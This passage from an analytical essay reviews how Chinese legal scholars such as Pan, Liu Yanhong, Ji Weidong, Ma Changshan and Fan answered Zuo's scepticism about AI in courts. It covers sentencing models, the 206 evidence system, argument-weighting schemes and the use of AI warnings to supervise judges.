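Lawyers and engineers still designed the overall structure of this graph from the top down, as in 2019. But the team chose that method, and Qiu and colleagues give no error rates or comparison with a graph that a language model built alone. Their work shows that experts remain useful but leaves open whether current models could do the task without them. A language model can also read a statute directly, so some tools may no longer need a complete graph. A graph remains valuable because it gives people a fixed reference for checking the model's answer.

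Language models also narrow the gap between predictions and reasons. An older model might return only "seven months", but a language model can cite Article 264, apply it to the facts and explain the effect of returning the phone. Yu nonetheless places language models in the same data-based tradition as earlier machine learning, and a fluent explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Zuo has a similar worry about judges' written reasons. In both cases, a partial remedy is that others can test and challenge the argument, whatever produced it. The parties can't do this if they never see the output, as often happens to defence lawyers with the 206 system.

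Reading judgments more accurately cannot recover the ones that were never published. A language model that read all 520 judgments in the invented example without a mistake would still estimate citizens' chances of winning at one in thirteen, unless it also learned how courts had chosen what to publish. Qiu and colleagues stress quality over quantity, and cite a model for which 1,000 high-quality examples might be more useful than 100,000 ordinary ones. That may be true for teaching a model to apply a rule, but estimating how often citizens win requires a representative sample, which a thousand judgments chosen for their quality would not provide.

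Language models also reduce the need for programmers who can write extraction rules, but courts still need people who can tell whether a tool's legal answers are right. Checking those answers requires test cases with agreed answers, lawyers to settle the disputed ones, and someone to measure the errors. Guo and Yang found that China had no common standard for evaluating such tools, which suggests that this part of the shortage Zuo described persisted in 2025.

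## How Chinese scholars cited and answered the essay

Sun and Lü's survey cites Zuo's essay once, for its list of four forms of legal AI. Just before the citation, they describe AI-assisted judging as the trend of a revolution in judicial technology. They do not mention Zuo's doubts about it.

Li Zheng's article and *Human Judges* drew on the essay's criticisms. *Human Judges* comes closest to building on Zuo's doubts, since it also argues that AI should remain an assistant. Yang cites "Hot and Cold" instead of the essay, as a source on the growth of investment in legal AI, so here too a sceptic's work was used as background on a growing field.

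Disagreement with Zuo is easier to find in articles that do not mention his essay. Liu Yanhong, Ji Weidong and Ma Changshan published articles in 2019 and 2020 that do not cite it in their notes, and Pan Yonglu's article appeared within months of Zuo's. All four took positions in the same debate but were not replying to him.

Zuo had complained that scholars hardly studied legal AI in use. Sun and Lü's survey shows that some were doing so by the end of 2018. Zhu Binbin and Zhu Xingdong examined software that sends judges similar criminal cases and found that its results fell short in relevance, coverage and ordering. Ge Xiang studied the Shanghai courts' assistant for administrative cases and concluded that legal experts still had to build a general base of legal knowledge. Both articles came out after Zuo's essay, and their findings resemble what judges in "C city" told him.

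### Keeping the decision with the judge

Pan, who worked at Shanghai's high court, was more optimistic about the courts' tools than Zuo. In *人工智能介入司法领域路径分析*, on how AI should enter the courts, Pan (2018) reports that a sentencing assistant in Hainan cut the time judges spent on standard sentencing cases by about half. By December 2017, 307 judges in 25 courts had used it to produce 1,423 sentencing tables, fewer than five per judge. Pan does not say how long the judges had been using the system, but the figure supports Zuo's complaint that AI was applied too little at least as well as it supports Pan's optimism.

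Pan's figures for the 206 system are also modest. By the end of June 2017, users had entered 60 cases containing 19,316 items of evidence, and the system had found 48 defects, about one for every 400 items. Without a count of the defects a careful lawyer would have found, nobody can tell whether the files were clean or the system missed most of their defects.

Pan accepts that AI should enter the courts and asks how far it should go. The police can use software to see what evidence to collect and to find contradictions, but only a judge should decide what the evidence proves. When the 206 system finds a conflict between a witness's account and camera footage, someone must still decide whether the witness is mistaken or the camera's clock is wrong. Pan argues that a judge has to hear the case in person and answer for the result, and that much of what judges know from experience is tacit.

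Pan argues that AI cannot easily do this work and that it should not, because human beings must judge human conduct by standards they share. Better software could refute the first claim, but no level of accuracy would refute the second. Zuo criticises legal AI in the essay on practical grounds. Pan therefore supports the modest role that Zuo's four forms give to AI, but for different reasons and with more faith in the existing tools. Shuai's limit on AI is closer to Zuo's practical concerns, as Shuai finds that such systems have trouble recognising and reasoning about complex, high-profile and novel cases.

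Pan also warned that judges must not come to depend on AI and give up their own judgment. Wu and Lin found that a rule leaving the final decision to a person does not prevent this, since Shanghai's prosecutors struggled to depart from the 206 system's recommendations.

### False problems

Liu Yanhong, a criminal lawyer at Southeast University, criticized the scholarship much more harshly than Zuo did. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-intellectualism in AI Legal Scholarship"), Liu Yanhong (2019) accuses colleagues of attaching the label "AI" to ordinary legal questions. Some articles treated theft through cash machines as a problem of the AI age, although China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Others started from the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015, which Liu attributes to ordinary automatic machinery. In response to the idea of punishing robots by deleting their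 data, Liu points out that repair shops delete data from devices every day without any criminal conviction.

Most of these targets concern the law of AI rather than court software. Liu argues that dictation and automatic search in courts are conveniences, no different in kind from a clerk switching from handwriting to typing. In Liu's view, more ambitious tools might at best help judges treat similar cases alike, and they could carry their makers' biases. Liu adds that courts had not yet properly discussed why they needed such tools.

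Liu agrees with Zuo's complaint about academic excitement but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. Zuo wanted statisticians and computer scientists in law schools, while Liu wants scholars to return to legal doctrine, the systematic interpretation of existing rules, because in Liu's view AI has not challenged its foundations. Doctrine works well against proposals to punish robots, since a criminal lawyer can show that they serve none of the purposes of punishment. But it can't establish whether Shanghai's system finds missing signatures, which takes the kind of measurement Zuo asked for. Liu's comparison with typing is also dated, because courts in Suzhou now use software to draft judgments.

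### What happens to legal argument

Ji Weidong, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, agreed with Zuo about the current state of legal AI but worried more about what would happen if it succeeded. Ji considered the technology far from its goals and described Chinese judicial data as poor in quality and inconsistent in format, so that programs may repeat old errors. Both Ji's article and Liu's came from major state-funded projects on big data and the modernisation of trials, so state research money in this field supported criticism as well as software.

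Ji's main concern is legal argument, in which each side makes claims, the other objects, and either may have to give ground. Suppose a court's theft software has fields for the phone's value and the defendant's previous convictions, but none for his belief that the phone was his own. His lawyer can still raise the mistake in court, but the hearing may become a formality if the judge starts from the software's result. Ji finds it paradoxical that courts adopt algorithms to remove personal bias, yet when nobody can inspect the algorithm, its designers' hidden choices replace the parties' open disagreement.

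Ji tries to make argument itself computable rather than concluding that courts should abandon AI. Ji draws on a catalogue of 64 legal commonplaces compiled by the German scholar Gerhard Struck, such as "hear the other side" and "doubt favours the accused". Ji also weights arguments by their connections, and illustrates this with a network of six. One argument has links to four others, two have three links each, one has two, and two have one each, so the argument with four links ranks highest.

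Ji then scores each argument by adding up its neighbours' links. The four-link argument's neighbours have 1, 1, 3 and 3 links, so it scores 8. Each three-link argument has neighbours with 4, 3 and 2 links, so it scores 9 and ranks higher. After Ji repeats this step until the scores settle, the two three-link arguments still rank highest, at 1.00 compared with 0.89 for the four-link argument.

The calculation shows which arguments are central to a network, but not which should win. A defence that lawyers seldom connect to anything else may still be decisive in the one case where it applies. Ji also suggests counting how often principles appear in judgments, the media and online opinion, which would give popular arguments extra weight in court. Like predicting sentences from past ones, this method treats what people usually say as a measure of what the law requires. Ji's warning still holds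 even though this remedy is weak, and it shifts the discussion from whether the tools worked, which was Zuo's question, to what a trial would lose if they did.

### How much had AI changed the courts?

Ma Changshan, of East China University of Political Science and Law, comes closest to answering Zuo. Ma argues that AI was already reshaping justice by moving hearings online, turning rules into code, modelling decisions and automating court services. In 2019, 97.8% of Chinese courts supported online filing and 58.2% supported online hearings.

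These figures count the courts that offered each service, not the cases that used it, and neither service needs AI. Ma defines judicial AI to include the network and digital technology it works with, so a video hearing counts. Zuo's list also included digitised information, but he complained about the intelligent tools that were supposed to follow from it. Both could be right, since courts may have moved online quickly while their similar-case systems remained poor.

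Ma makes a bolder claim about decisions. The 206 system's sentencing model for theft learned from 300,000 cases across the country, and Ma expects such a model to pool the wisdom of all the judges who decided them, because their individual errors cancel out. But errors cancel out only if they differ from judge to judge. If sentences vary at random by several months but every judge gives migrant workers two months too many, averaging 300,000 sentences removes the random variation and leaves the extra two months. Ma thinks judges are unlikely to share a prejudice because they have the same training, but that training could also spread one.

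The second half of Ma's article is more cautious and supports Zuo on several points. Like Zuo, Ma thinks that political influences on a judgment may leave no record. Some cases also have no agreed answer for a program to learn. To show how law and compassion can conflict in a judge's decision, Ma uses the case of Liao Dan, who forged a hospital's payment stamps to get treatment for his wife's kidney failure and avoided more than 170,000 yuan in fees. In 2012 a Beijing court gave him a suspended sentence of three years.

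Ma also raises a problem about appeals that better data would not solve. If all four levels of Chinese courts use the same algorithm, an appeal court will get the same answer as the court below and be less likely to correct it. If each level has its own algorithm, someone must ensure that the algorithms are equally good. Ma concludes that AI should remain an assistant even as it improves.

### From helping judges to supervising them

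These scholars mostly discuss AI as a tool for judges or parties. Fan asks instead what digital systems allow a judge's superiors to do. Zuo had already listed systems that predict and supervise judgments, but his test for legal AI was whether it helped judges.

Fan compares the digital court to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard in a central tower can see every cell. The prisoners cannot tell when the guard is watching, so they behave as if he always were. Similarly, a court's leaders can open a case file at any time without the judge knowing. Fan is mainly describing this hierarchy behind the courtroom. Ma had applied the same image to the courtroom itself to make the opposite point, that online hearings let the participants see one another on equal terms.

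Fan describes a system in Shanghai that compares a judge's actions with set standards and issues warnings at 23 points. Another, at the intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang province, tracks 60 risk indicators and gives red, yellow or blue alerts. Some of the systems Fan describes work silently and intervene only when a judge breaks a rule or seems likely to. Ma reports a similar function in Shanghai's criminal system, which compares a draft judgment with earlier ones and, if the judge insists on a different result, sends the draft to the head of the division for discussion.

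A tool that doesn't help judges can therefore still work as a way to supervise them. Suppose a judge wants to give the café thief four months because he returned the phone, but the model was trained on judgments that rarely mention returned goods and predicts seven. The judge knows the estimate is poor and would never have asked for it. But a four-month sentence will trigger a warning and a conversation with the division head, while a six-month sentence will not. If many judges choose six, later judgments will move towards the model's estimate, and the model will look more accurate than it was.

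Judges have reasons to avoid such warnings, because their assessments affect their rank, their bonuses and whether they remain judges. Fan argues that a judge who weighs these consequences will use less discretion and meet the formal standard. This is plausible, but Fan's evidence is mainly court policies and descriptions of the systems. Comparing sentences from before and after a court introduced warnings would be better evidence, because it could show whether sentences became more uniform in cases that deserved different treatment.

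Some supervision is also desirable. Ma notes that data analysis makes it easier to find cases decided for money or favours, and a judge who has taken a bribe may trigger the same warning as one who has noticed a good reason for leniency. The value of the warning depends largely on whether the division head reads the judge's reasons or simply wants the warning cleared.

Fan's objection exposes a gap in Zuo's test. When judges in Jiangsu said they did not use the "smart trial" system, Zuo reasonably took this as a sign of failure. But disuse would be an incomplete measure of a system that also reports to supervisors, because such a system can put pressure on judges even when they ignore its advice.

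The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on regulating and strengthening the use of AI in the courts bars AI from replacing judges however far the technology advances, and lets users decline or stop using AI assistance at any time. This is close to Pan's position. But the opinion does not remove Fan's worry, because it allows courts to use AI results as a reference for supervising and managing trials as well as for deciding them. A judge is less free to ignore a suggested sentence if the division head can see the same suggestion.

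### Zuo's later work

In 2020 Zuo published another article on judicial AI in China, *从通用化走向专门化* ("From General-Purpose to Specialised"). He had complained in "Hot and Cold" that most tools on the legal market were general-purpose, and his main proposal now was to move to specialised ones. This proposal is more practical than a call for better AI, because a court can test a specialised tool on the task it was built for.

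Jia Yu, president of Shanghai's high court, has since promoted a similar approach, building what he calls a digital court out of tools for concrete tasks. In March 2024 he published a newspaper article, cited by Fan, whose title says that building digital courts is by no means a slogan. This is the most direct official answer to the kind of complaint Zuo made, though only results from the individual tools could show that it succeeds. Specialisation does not resolve Fan's objection, however, because a judge would find it harder to dismiss a warning from a program built for theft sentencing than one from a crude general tool, even when the judge had good reason to depart from it.

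In *AI法官的时代会到来吗* ("Will the Age of the AI Judge Come?", 2021), Zuo compared judicial AI in China and abroad and took up the larger question of whether AI will replace judges.
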